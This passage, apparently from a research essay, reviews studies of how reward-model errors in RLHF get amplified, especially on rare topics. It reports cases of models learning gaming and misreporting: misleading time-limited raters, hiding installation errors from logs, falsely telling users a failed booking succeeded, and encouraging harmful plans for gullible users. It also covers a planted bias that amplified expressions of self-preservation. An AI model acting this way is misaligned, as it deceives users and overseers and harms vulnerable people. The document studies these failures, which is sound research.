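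The win rates probably overstate the benefit, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The researchers did this deliberately to remove disagreement between the two roles. HealthBench, a more independent check, shows a smaller but consistent gain from strong examples. The gain is less clearly linked to accuracy among the strongest answers. On pairs of strong answers, refinement raised the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 from 40% to 48–49%, with ties counted as wrong. Rubrics refined with four pairs from a single strong model agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often than those refined with answers from 16 models, but produced slightly weaker policies.

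A rubric, like a reference answer, helps with a rare fact only if the person who wrote it knows the fact. The experiments hardly test this, because the researchers excluded trivia and anything that required expert knowledge when they selected the general prompts by hand.

Ordinary ranking accuracy still matters in practice. Gui and colleagues devised a statistic based only on the highest-ranked answers, which was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where limiting n would help. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on their benchmark predicted best-of-n results well, and that it was necessary but not sufficient for good results from reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, found that reward models with higher scores on an earlier version of that benchmark did not always produce better policies. It suggests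 that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking matters more once benchmark scores are above about 90. In its training runs, answers tended to grow longer with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

### Rare topics and top scores

A reward model can judge most answers on a rare topic correctly and still misjudge the ones it scores highest. Suppose specialists have compared thousands of answers about canon law, and the reward model reliably scores correct answers above incorrect ones when both are of ordinary length. It may still give its highest score to a 5,000-word answer full of impressive but irrelevant citations, because the specialists never saw an answer like that. More comparisons on canon law would not help unless they included such answers.

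Conversely, a reward model with no information about village churches may give every date nearly the same low score. It is then useless for choosing between dates, but no date gets an inflated score that training could exploit. The same model may rank even the best tomato sauce recipes correctly.

The two problems can also occur together. Kang and colleagues' standard reward model overrated claims it couldn't check in biographies of unfamiliar people. When this happens, the answers with the most invented claims may get the highest scores. Nobody seems to have measured whether the upper tail of reward errors is heavier on rare topics. That would require a large set of prompts sorted by rarity, many answers to each prompt, and a reliable way to tell which answers are right.

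## When training acts on an error nobody catches

Suppose a reward model overrates a false date for the village church. That date becomes more common only if the training prompts include a question about the church's date and the policy gives the false one often enough for training to reinforce it. The third premise assumes both conditions hold, but either can fail on rare topics.

### Whether training reaches the error

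The topic in the earlier example accounts for one prompt in 50,000. InstructGPT's last stage used 31,000 prompts, so if OpenAI had drawn them at random, the topic would have had a 46% chance of coming up at least once. With so few prompts, training puts almost no direct pressure on the policy's answers about the topic, however wrong the reward model is. Those answers depend mostly on what the policy learned elsewhere. Collecting comparisons on the topic would change little, because the reward model hardly ever scores answers about it during training.

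But when a topic is rare in the comparisons and common among the training prompts, training strongly influences the policy's answers on that topic, using scores that are a poor guide to their quality. A company might fit its reward model to general chat and then train its policy on 10,000 medical questions for a new health service. If the policy writes 16 answers to each question, and 1% of the answers cite a guideline that doesn't exist, the reward model will score about 1,600 such answers after seeing hardly any medical comparisons.

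Malik and colleagues found a general form of this mismatch when they trained an eight-billion-parameter policy against 17 reward models. Most reward models of at least decent quality led to similarly good policies, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. But results dropped significantly when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the policy's. This suggests that a good benchmark score helps little if the reward model was trained on prompts unlike the policy's, though it doesn't test the effect of rarity, because the two sources probably differed in more than their topics.

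Best-of-n has no such gap between training and use if a service applies it to every question. When a user asks about canon law, the reward model selects among the candidate answers, even if the topic never came up in training.

The second condition is about answers. In the exact solution to the training objective, a two-point reward advantage multiplies an answer's odds by exp(2/β). The table assumes that the reward model overrates one false answer by two points and scores all the others equally. The last column gives the chance that the false answer appears at least once in 64 samples, which is also the chance that best-of-64 returns it.

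| Starting probability | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 | Appears in 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 36% | over 99.9% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.5% | over 99.9% | 0.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 0.005% | 99.8% | 0.006% |

With β at 1 or 0.5, an answer that starts at one in a million stays below one in ten thousand, but with β at 0.1, it gets most of the probability. Researchers often use even smaller values. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05, and Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set it to 0.0001. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, which varies between reward models. But if rewards were on the same scale as in the example, the exact solution at either of these values would give nearly all the probability to the false answer, even if it started at one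 in a million.

At such settings, what mainly protects against very improbable answers is that real training stops long before it reaches the exact solution. A policy would have to answer the same question about 690,000 times to have an even chance of producing a one-in-a-million answer once. For an answer that starts at 1%, it would need only 69 attempts, so stopping early does not protect against it.

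Some evidence suggests that training usually keeps a model close to its starting policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a 2022 Anthropic study in which reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from that policy, which suggests fairly small changes. But this KL divergence is an average over prompts. Raising a false answer from 1% to 36% takes about one nat of KL divergence on that prompt. If the topic makes up one prompt in 50,000, the average rises by only 0.00002 nats, far too little to notice.

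### How far a low starting probability protects

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that reward errors on improbable answers have little effect for a limited time. They study a policy that answers a single prompt. Each answer has a list of numerical features, a weighted sum of the features gives it a raw score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. This is called a linear softmax policy. Training changes the weights smoothly, in whatever direction raises the average proxy reward fastest, without a KL penalty. The raw score of an answer y then changes at the rate

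P(y) × advantage(y) × (length of y's feature vector)² + sum over other answers z of P(z) × advantage(z) × similarity(z, y)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The similarity of two answers is the inner product of their feature vectors, which is positive when the answers have a lot in common and zero when they are unrelated.

If all the answers are unrelated, only the first term remains, and an answer's raw score grows at a rate proportional to the answer's probability. An improbable answer's score therefore grows very slowly at first. If the reward model overrates one answer and scores the rest equally, that answer takes roughly 10,000 times as long to become the most likely answer when its starting probability is one in a million as when it is 1%.

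Their Proposition 2 covers related answers too. Suppose the proxy reward is wrong only on a certain set of answers, and that the set's total starting probability is at most

2ε / (D × exp(10B²T))

Here D is the largest error in the set and B is the length of the longest feature vector. Until time T, the trained policy will then give any group of answers a probability within ε of what accurate rewards would have produced. Every answer affects every update in this model, so the proof doesn't rely on the policy failing to sample the misjudged answers. They make almost no difference because they are improbable.

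The guarantee covers only a short period of training, however. Rewards in the model lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible error is 2. With B at 1 and ε at 1%, the set's starting probability must be at most one in 2.2 million for the guarantee to last until T = 1, and one in 49 billion for T = 2. With two unrelated answers whose rewards are 1 and −1, one unit of time only moves the policy from an even split to about 72% for the better answer. Errors don't necessarily do damage once the guarantee ends, and the takeover times above suggest that the protection actually lasts much longer.

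An answer that scores below the policy's current average tends to lose probability anyway, so it also rarely matters if the reward model rates a terrible answer as merely bad. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help. If that answer starts out common, it can gain probability so quickly that the best answer falls behind, and Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. In simulations, they gave the best answer a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. With these rewards, the policy settled on the mediocre answer and stayed there. When they wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 as well, the policy went straight to the best one.

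The same effect makes rare facts more vulnerable, because a false answer can spread even when the reward model prefers the right one. Suppose the policy gives the church's right date 1% of the time and a particular false date 20% of the time. The reward model scores the right date at 1, the false date at 0 and everything else at −1. If the answers are unrelated, the policy's raw score for the false date at first rises almost nine times as fast as its raw score for the right date. Training may eventually correct this, but a real run may end first, and the right answer to an obscure question may well start out less likely than a false one.

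Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real model, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. They asked it to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success led it to learn both. In some other cases, half credit worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

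The theory about improbable answers has less support from experiments. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each, and looked for measures of reward model accuracy that predicted the gain in quality. Forgiving mistakes on answers that scored below the policy's average usually improved the prediction, but giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help. Even the best measures had correlations below 0.4 with the gain, so none would be reliable for choosing a reward model.

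### Habits that spread between topics

Proposition 2 protects against errors only if the total probability of all the misjudged answers is small. That total can be large even though almost any particular 200-word answer has a negligible probability. If the reward model overrates every confident answer to a question, and the policy begins by answering confidently half the time, the total is 50% and the guarantee doesn't apply. The second term in the formula may also speed up the shift toward confident answers, because reinforcing one raises the scores of others like it.

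Habits can also spread between prompts, a case that Shang and colleagues leave open. Suppose a policy has a single tendency to sound confident that applies equally to every topic. Raters rightly prefer confident answers about cooking, by half a point. With β at 0.5, training on cooking raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 73%. The policy now also sounds more confident about canon law, although no training prompt mentioned it and the reward model made no error.

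A topic that is rare in both the comparisons and the training prompts is therefore not safe just because training seldom reaches it. The effect can also be good, since a policy that learns to check its reasoning on cookery may do the same on canon law. (Whether training teaches a policy to guess instead of admitting ignorance is a question for a later section.)

Experiments show that bad rewards in one area can change behaviour elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad answers makes a model misbehave more broadly. In one experiment, graders rewarded reasoning models for incorrect answers on a narrow set of prompts during reinforcement learning. The models became increasingly misaligned as training went on, and the effect was substantially stronger in those with no previous safety training. The paper suggests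 that the starting model's behaviour may matter more when a model learns from its own answers than when it imitates answers from elsewhere, which would fit the importance of starting probabilities.

However, the graders in that experiment rewarded wrong answers on purpose. A reward model with a gap in its knowledge would approve scattered wrong answers among many correct judgements, which is a much weaker training signal. The experiment shows that the effects of a bad reward can spread from one topic to another, but not that a few uncaught errors about medieval bishops are enough to make that happen.

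### When the policy writes both answers

The policy also affects which answers raters see, because developers usually draw both answers in a comparison from the model they are training. If the policy gives the date 1524 in 90% of its answers and the correct date, 1424, in the rest, both answers will give 1524 in 81% of pairs. Only 18% of pairs will include both dates. In the 82% where the dates match, even a historian's preference would give the reward model no information about which date is right.

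In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show that this can have worse effects than missing information. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it tended to write either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst.

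When GPT-4.1 labelled the pairs, the word "AI" appeared only in the preferred answer in 41% of them and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%. When people did the labelling, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. The labels were reasonable, since the preferred answers were better. But a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels also learned to score answers higher for containing the word. In pairs that were otherwise similar, it scored the version with "AI" higher 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 chose the version without it 79% of the time.

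Training raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%, both with reinforcement learning and with direct preference optimisation. Best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. The same method also amplified sexist claims, brand promotion and expressions of a wish for self-preservation, among other things.

Hahm and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one part of the set-up at a time.

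- The trigger words were unnecessary. A model trained to link "AI" with quality on all prompts went from 45% to 97% under best-of-16.
- The link with quality was essential. When answers with "AI" were only slightly better, the share rose from 11% to 33%, and when they were no better, it didn't rise.
- Four outside reward models that disliked the word still raised its frequency under best-of-n, because they preferred the better answers and those contained it.
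- The biased comparisons also affected models without the built-in link. Training raised the share from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in another.

The researchers also mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, they produced about as much amplification under best-of-n as the original biased dataset. This matters for rare topics because a small number of comparisons can teach a reward model a preference that it applies widely.

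A rater could see the word "AI", but the labels could not show that she had chosen the answer in spite of it. A false claim about canon law would be harder to keep out, because she might not know it was false. To be reinforced, it would only need to appear more often in the better-written answers. That could happen if a policy writes fluent, detailed answers when it invents facts and short, awkward ones when it doesn't. But the link could also run the other way, since a model may write better about things it knows. Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained the link into their model, and say that whether it arises in ordinary training is an open question.

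They also found no good way to remove the bias. They could look for prompts on which the policy's answers fell into two separate groups with different rewards, but this test had a false positive rate of 56%. They also tried three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. Two held the share of answers with "AI" to 59% and 67%, but the resulting policies beat the starting policy in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. The third let the share reach 100%, and its policy won more than 90% of comparisons.

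### Fresh comparisons on current answers

The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers, but how well this works depends on timing. Suppose a false date appears in 1% of answers. Only 2% of pairs will then have it in exactly one answer. Once the date appears in 36% of answers, that share is 46%, and raters who know the right date have many chances to correct the mistake. If developers wait until it appears in 99% of answers, the share falls back to 2%.

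Hahm and colleagues saw this when they tried the remedy on their biased model. After the first round of training, nearly all the answers contained "AI", so most new pairs had it in both answers and gave no evidence of whether it was desirable. These pairs diluted the earlier biased ones, and by the fifth round the bias grew much more slowly. But quality also improved more slowly, because bias and quality were still linked in the policy's answers.

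Wolf and colleagues tested repeated labelling without a planted bias. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together worked best. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

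Starting each round from the original policy was also more reliable than continuing from an earlier round's policy, which often failed to recover from over-optimisation in that round. A false fact learned in one round might therefore persist even after the reward model stops rewarding it.

Labelling after every small batch is more efficient still, according to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, updating both the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. Their method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to choose which two answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a standard method that used 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers. They project that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with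 the standard one, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

This is an impressive result for average quality, but it may not carry over to rare topics. The method chooses between answers but takes the prompts in random order. A topic that makes up one prompt in 50,000 would get four comparisons on average out of 200,000, but only 0.4 out of 20,000, and its chance of getting none would rise from 2% to 67%. The final test would be unlikely to reveal this, because its 1,000 prompts would include such a topic only about 2% of the time. A company that used the efficiency gain to buy fewer labels could end up covering rare topics less well than before. It would do better to spend the savings on labels for neglected topics.

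Fresh labels also cover only answers that the policy produces. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that standard online sampling relies entirely on the policy's randomness. The sample will include the false answers that training has made common, so this is less of a problem for catching them than for teaching the right date, which may never appear in a comparison. Adding an answer from a specialist or a search engine to the comparison would help.

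Wolf and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues both used a larger reward model to label answers and to measure success, so the labels were correct by definition, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The experiments show that fresh labels reduce errors the labeller can recognise, but they can't show what happens when a rater doesn't know whether 1424 or 1524 is right. If raters chose at random, their labels would gradually remove an undeserved advantage, but if they preferred confident answers, their labels could strengthen the error.

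Some developers may want to update the reward model without collecting more human feedback. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, had a policy write ten answers to each prompt and grouped the ones with the same meaning. If the largest group was big enough, they created a comparison in which an answer from that group beat one from outside it. Retraining on these comparisons raised the policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated judges, and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human ones. But if a policy answers 1524 nine times out of ten, this method will create a comparison in favour of 1524 even if 1524 is wrong. The method is useful when a policy's most common answer is usually right, which is least likely for rare facts.

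### Labelling where the policy and reward model disagree

Developers with a limited labelling budget need some way to find likely errors. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, (a third Liu) suggest looking for answers that the policy finds unlikely but the reward model likes, or the reverse. For several sampled answers to a prompt, they compute

conflict = |standardised reward − standardised log-probability|

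Standardising means subtracting the average for that prompt's answers and dividing by their standard deviation. An answer whose reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is 0.5 below has a conflict score of 2. The method selects prompts where the policy and the reward model rank the answers differently, keeps those with a high average conflict score, and sends their answers for labelling.

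Their safety experiment comes unusually close to testing missing coverage. The dataset divides harmful requests into 19 categories. The researchers trained the policy on seven and the reward model on eight, with one in common, which left five that neither was trained on. Environmental damage was one of those five. When a prompt asked how to hide the dumping of toxic chemicals, the reward model gave 3.91 to an answer that explained how. It gave only 3.48 to a cautious answer about violence, a category it was trained on. This is a single example that the researchers selected, but it is the kind of error that the second premise predicts.

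The table shows the average score that the resulting policies received from a separate, better-trained reward model, which also supplied the new labels. For each task, the rows with new labels use the same number of labels and the conflict threshold that worked best.

| Training | Safety (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| New labels on random answers | −0.64 | 1.03 |
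| New labels on high-conflict answers | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Choosing answers by conflict clearly beat random choice in both tasks, and the margins were similar when GPT-4o supplied the labels. Liu and colleagues also found that a higher threshold gave better results with fewer labels, and take this as evidence that the most extreme conflicts are the most useful to label. But random labels also worked better at the highest threshold, despite being fewer. The threshold didn't affect which answers they covered, so something else must account for part of the improvement. The comparisons between conflict and random choice at the same threshold are more convincing.

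The method can't find errors on which the policy and the reward model agree, and this limitation matters especially for rare facts. If the policy usually dates the church to 1524 and the reward model scores 1524 highest, the conflict score will be low and nobody will check the date. Liu and colleagues consider agreement fairly safe because they assume that the policy is strong to begin with, which is reasonable for cookery but less so for rare facts. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that similar models often share mistakes, and building the policy and the reward model from the same pretrained model, as Kang and colleagues advise, probably makes shared mistakes more common. Developers could reserve some labels for prompts on which the two models agree, preferably with a source for the rater to consult.

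## Experiments in which the grader cannot see enough

Most of the experiments on over-optimisation and repeated labelling used a larger reward model in place of human raters, so they could not test whether people would be fooled. Testing the whole argument requires human judgements of a policy's answers before and after training, and an independent way to tell which answers are right. Researchers can then see whether training made the answers better or only more likely to win raters' approval.

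### Raters with a few minutes for each answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on reading and programming. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the right answers. The programming problems came from APPS, where a program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

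Both policies had seven billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained the reading policy twice, each time with a different reward model. One was trained on people's verdicts on about 8,500 arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other on about 39,000 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The team had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they used a rule that imitated a human rater. People in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the rule gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude rule predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people).

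After the model was trained, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after training, and both earned more for correct judgements. The readers could consult the passage, but its 5,000 tokens take about 15 minutes to read, so most could only search it for evidence. The students could run the program on their own tests.

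| Training run | False passes, before and after | All misjudged answers, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. False passes rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 percentage points for programming, though the paper's summary gives these figures as percentages. Raters passed wrong answers between 1.5 and 1.6 times as often as before. In the first run they misjudged 58.5% of answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

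Wen and colleagues counted false passes only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. This leaves roughly 100 questions per run, so any of the rises could easily be off by ten points. But most raters, from 71% to 90% depending on the run, made more errors on the trained policy's answers. Raters also spent at least as much time on those answers.

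When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the policies for true correctness, correctness improved and false passes rose much less. So the faulty reward seems to be responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The raters' comments suggest how wrong answers got past them. The reading policy invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the evidence was more relevant and the arguments were more consistent. One rater agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the policy had made up. After training, the programming policy wrote longer, more tangled loops and conditions and fewer separate functions, so raters relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The program it wrote for the same problem before training passed 58% of the full set, but its clear layout let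 the rater find the mistake.

Training had rewarded the programming policy only for passing two easy tests from the dataset. Its wrong programs also passed tests that raters made up later, so it had learned something general about the tests people write. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect flawed code with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly recognised flawed code from a model with a deliberately planted fault, but theirs did little better than guessing on the trained policy.

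### What the reward model never saw

Three other researchers reran the reading experiment's code because they wanted to build on it, and came to think that an unusual set-up might have caused much of the effect. They don't dispute that optimising for feedback can reward misleading people, and one of them also worked on the study of user feedback described below.

Neither reward model received the passage when it scored the policy's answers. The reward model built for the task was also trained without the passages, so it could learn which arguments sounded convincing but had no way to check them.

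The policy also saw little of each passage, because the code cut it to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions for the researchers and judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. It answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full text, so its judgement carries some weight. The researchers had become suspicious because their trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Always choosing one letter doesn't reduce a policy's expected reward if neither the policy nor the reward model can find the answer.

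They then reran the experiment with the general reward model and several changes. They gave both models the full passage and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before choosing an answer, instead of justifying its choice afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. The proxy reward now rose with true quality.

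Another run kept the newer model and the new instructions but, as in the original, withheld the passages from the reward model and shortened them for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages mattered. But accuracy had fallen when the researchers reran the original code, and here it did not, so they concluded that the reward hacking had already disappeared. If they were right, the newer model or the new instructions must also have made a difference. The researchers did not find out which, partly because each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days.

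They defined reward hacking as a rise in proxy reward while accuracy falls, but Wen and colleagues found that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. A policy whose score improves while it keeps guessing might well have become better at misleading people. Only a human study could show whether it had, and the re-examination did not include one.

It also left two of the three original runs untested. The reading run with the task's own reward model had the same missing passages, so the same doubts apply. The faults were milder in the programming run. The experiment's code cut off the descriptions of about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. But the programming result is the most reliable of the three, because the researchers wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained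 most of it.

The original team published a reply alongside the re-examination. They described the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. They argued that a person with limited time can't check a long article either, and that earlier experiments on supervision had also withheld the text from the judges. They said they had not prompted the models to deceive anyone or rewarded deception as such. They added that popular training software commonly shortens long inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

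This is a better defense of the missing passages than of the shortened ones. Rushed raters are realistic, but a developer would rarely choose to train a policy on questions the policy can't answer. The re-examiners also pointed out that judges in the earlier experiments had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. They complained that the paper mentions none of these choices. That is slightly unfair, because Wen and colleagues list the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage, in an appendix, though a reader could easily miss it.

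### When neither side has the facts

The reading experiment is doubtful evidence about ordinary preference training, because a developer who found that the reward model was never given the text would fix the problem. For the rarest facts, however, a fix may not be available. If no prompt contains the village church's building records, and neither the reward model nor the policy learned the date in pretraining, both are in the same position as the models in the original set-up, even though that set-up is unlike normal practice on average.

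The reading runs differ in the information available to the policy and the checker. The run that rewarded true correctness is in the lower left of the table, on the assumption that it used the same shortened passages.

| | Checker has the facts | Checker lacks the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy has the facts | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% | Not tested |
| Policy mostly lacks the facts | Accuracy rose, and false passes rose much less | Accuracy stayed near 50%, and false passes rose by about 24 points |

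The re-examination gave the passages to both models, so its results can't show what would happen if only the policy had them. That situation is probably common. A policy may have learned a good deal of canon law that a rater, or a smaller reward model, never did. Training could still favour the truth if true claims are easier to argue for convincingly. But strong optimisation favours the most persuasive argument the policy can find, so a wrong answer can win even if most arguments for it are poor.

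The reading task also required the policy to choose an answer and defend it. A policy that didn't know the answer had to guess, so the experiment can't show whether training would have discouraged it from admitting ignorance. The newer model's run with shortened passages suggests that the outcome depends on the model and its instructions even when both sides lack the facts.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

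A rater may also lack the facts because the work took place out of her sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, (a different Lang) analyse this case mathematically. An assistant takes a series of steps, such as commands on a computer, and the resulting course of events has a true value to the rater. She sees only an observation, such as a log. From the log she forms a belief about what happened, and she judges the assistant by

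apparent value = sum over possible courses of events of (her probability for it × its true value)

She chooses between two logs by the Bradley-Terry formula, using their apparent values instead of their true ones. A reward model fitted to enough of these choices learns the apparent value, which training then maximises.

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install a piece of software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all attempts succeed, success is worth 6, and doing nothing is worth 0. A failure is worth −4 if the log shows the error and −6 if the assistant hides it, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs repair. When the log doesn't mention the software, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. If she thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, she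 values such a log at −1.5.

| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.25 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.5 |

Training on her choices would teach the assistant to hide errors. It would learn to show them only if she suspected a hidden failure behind more than two-thirds of silent logs. When Lang and colleagues simulated their version of this example, the assistant's behaviour changed exactly where their theory predicted.

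Their main theorem rests on a piece of bookkeeping. The rater overestimates a course of events if its apparent value is above its true value, and underestimates it if the reverse holds. For any policy, the averages obey

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Unless one policy is best in both respects, the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the policy that is truly best. This requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call an increase in overestimation that comes with a higher apparent value "deceptive inflation", and a decrease in underestimation that comes with a lower true value "overjustification". A policy that looks best without being best must therefore show at least one of them.

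In the example, hiding errors adds 2.25 points of overestimation, which makes it deceptive inflation. Overjustification can also leave the user worse off. In another example from the paper, a successful installation leaves no message, so a suspicious rater thinks the assistant may have done nothing. The assistant learns to produce a long log that the user doesn't want. Similarly, a correct date for the village church might look like a guess, and a policy could learn to add paragraphs of unwanted justification.

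The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the optimum, and it does not quantify the damage. But hiding an error is easy enough to discover that a policy could learn it from a few samples. "Deceptive" here means only that the policy's behaviour leads the rater to false beliefs and gains reward by doing so, whether or not the policy intends it.

The same breakdown applies to what Wen and colleagues measured. If answers are either right or wrong, and raters either accept or reject them, overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted (false passes), and underestimation is the share that are right but rejected. When approval rises and correctness doesn't, raters must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. In the human study, false passes rose steeply.

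In the installation example, the rater's belief about the policy is out of date. Once the policy always tries the installation and hides its failures, every silent log conceals a failure, but she still thinks only a quarter of them do. If she knew, she would value a silent log at −6 and would not overrate hiding errors. Lang and colleagues show that the gap vanishes for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the policy behaves, though they call this unrealistic. A more modest step would be to tell raters about tricks found in earlier rounds of training.

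Developers could instead try to correct for what raters can't see. This requires a good model of the raters' beliefs, and even a perfect model may not be enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so developers can't learn from any number of comparisons whether the rater would mind the suppression. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations where ordinary training failed to find the best policy. It succeeded in three, though they attribute one success to luck. The simulations used a synthetic rater whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly, and no company can count on knowing its raters' beliefs that well.

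### Users who reward harmful answers

Users often see even less of an assistant's work than raters do, and companies increasingly want to train on users' reactions because they are free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what such training might do to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. Each round of training used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones, to imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

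In one setting, the user wanted to book something like a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The user tended to give the model a bad rating if it admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as gambling or drugs, and gave high ratings to answers that encouraged it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging such temptations, and it told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that selling medicine from her workplace was a clever plan. Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after this kind of training.

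Few real users would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues varied the share who did. The users who rewarded it had descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when the gullible users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans and still answered everyone else appropriately.

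This fits the exact solution to the usual training objective, which treats every prompt separately. The description of the user is part of the prompt, so good behaviour towards 98% of users does not offset the reward for bad behaviour towards the other 2%. The researchers' selection method probably also contributed to the result. Only a sixteenth of conversations became positive examples, so if the 2% always gave the top ratings, they could supply nearly a third of those examples.

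A cue unrelated to weakness also worked. With equal numbers of both kinds of user, the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster when the only difference was that one kind liked red and the other liked blue. When nothing in the opening message distinguished them, the model inferred the user's type from the conversation, often incorrectly. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% with those who did not.

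This may be the experiment on bad feedback that comes closest to a blind spot on a rare topic. Feedback was misleading in a small, recognisable group of cases, and training changed the model's behaviour there while leaving it normal elsewhere. A model can detect the topic of a question at least as easily as a user's favourite colour. But a group that makes up 2% of conversations is a thousand times as common as a topic with one prompt in 50,000, and training on such a rare topic might never get far enough to teach the model anything. The simulated users also rewarded the same kind of bad answer every time, while raters who don't know a subject may make more scattered errors.

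On standard tests of flattery and toxicity, the model from the 2% experiment scored about the same as the original. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up as much as 75% of it, they did little to prevent the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The added examples did improve scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

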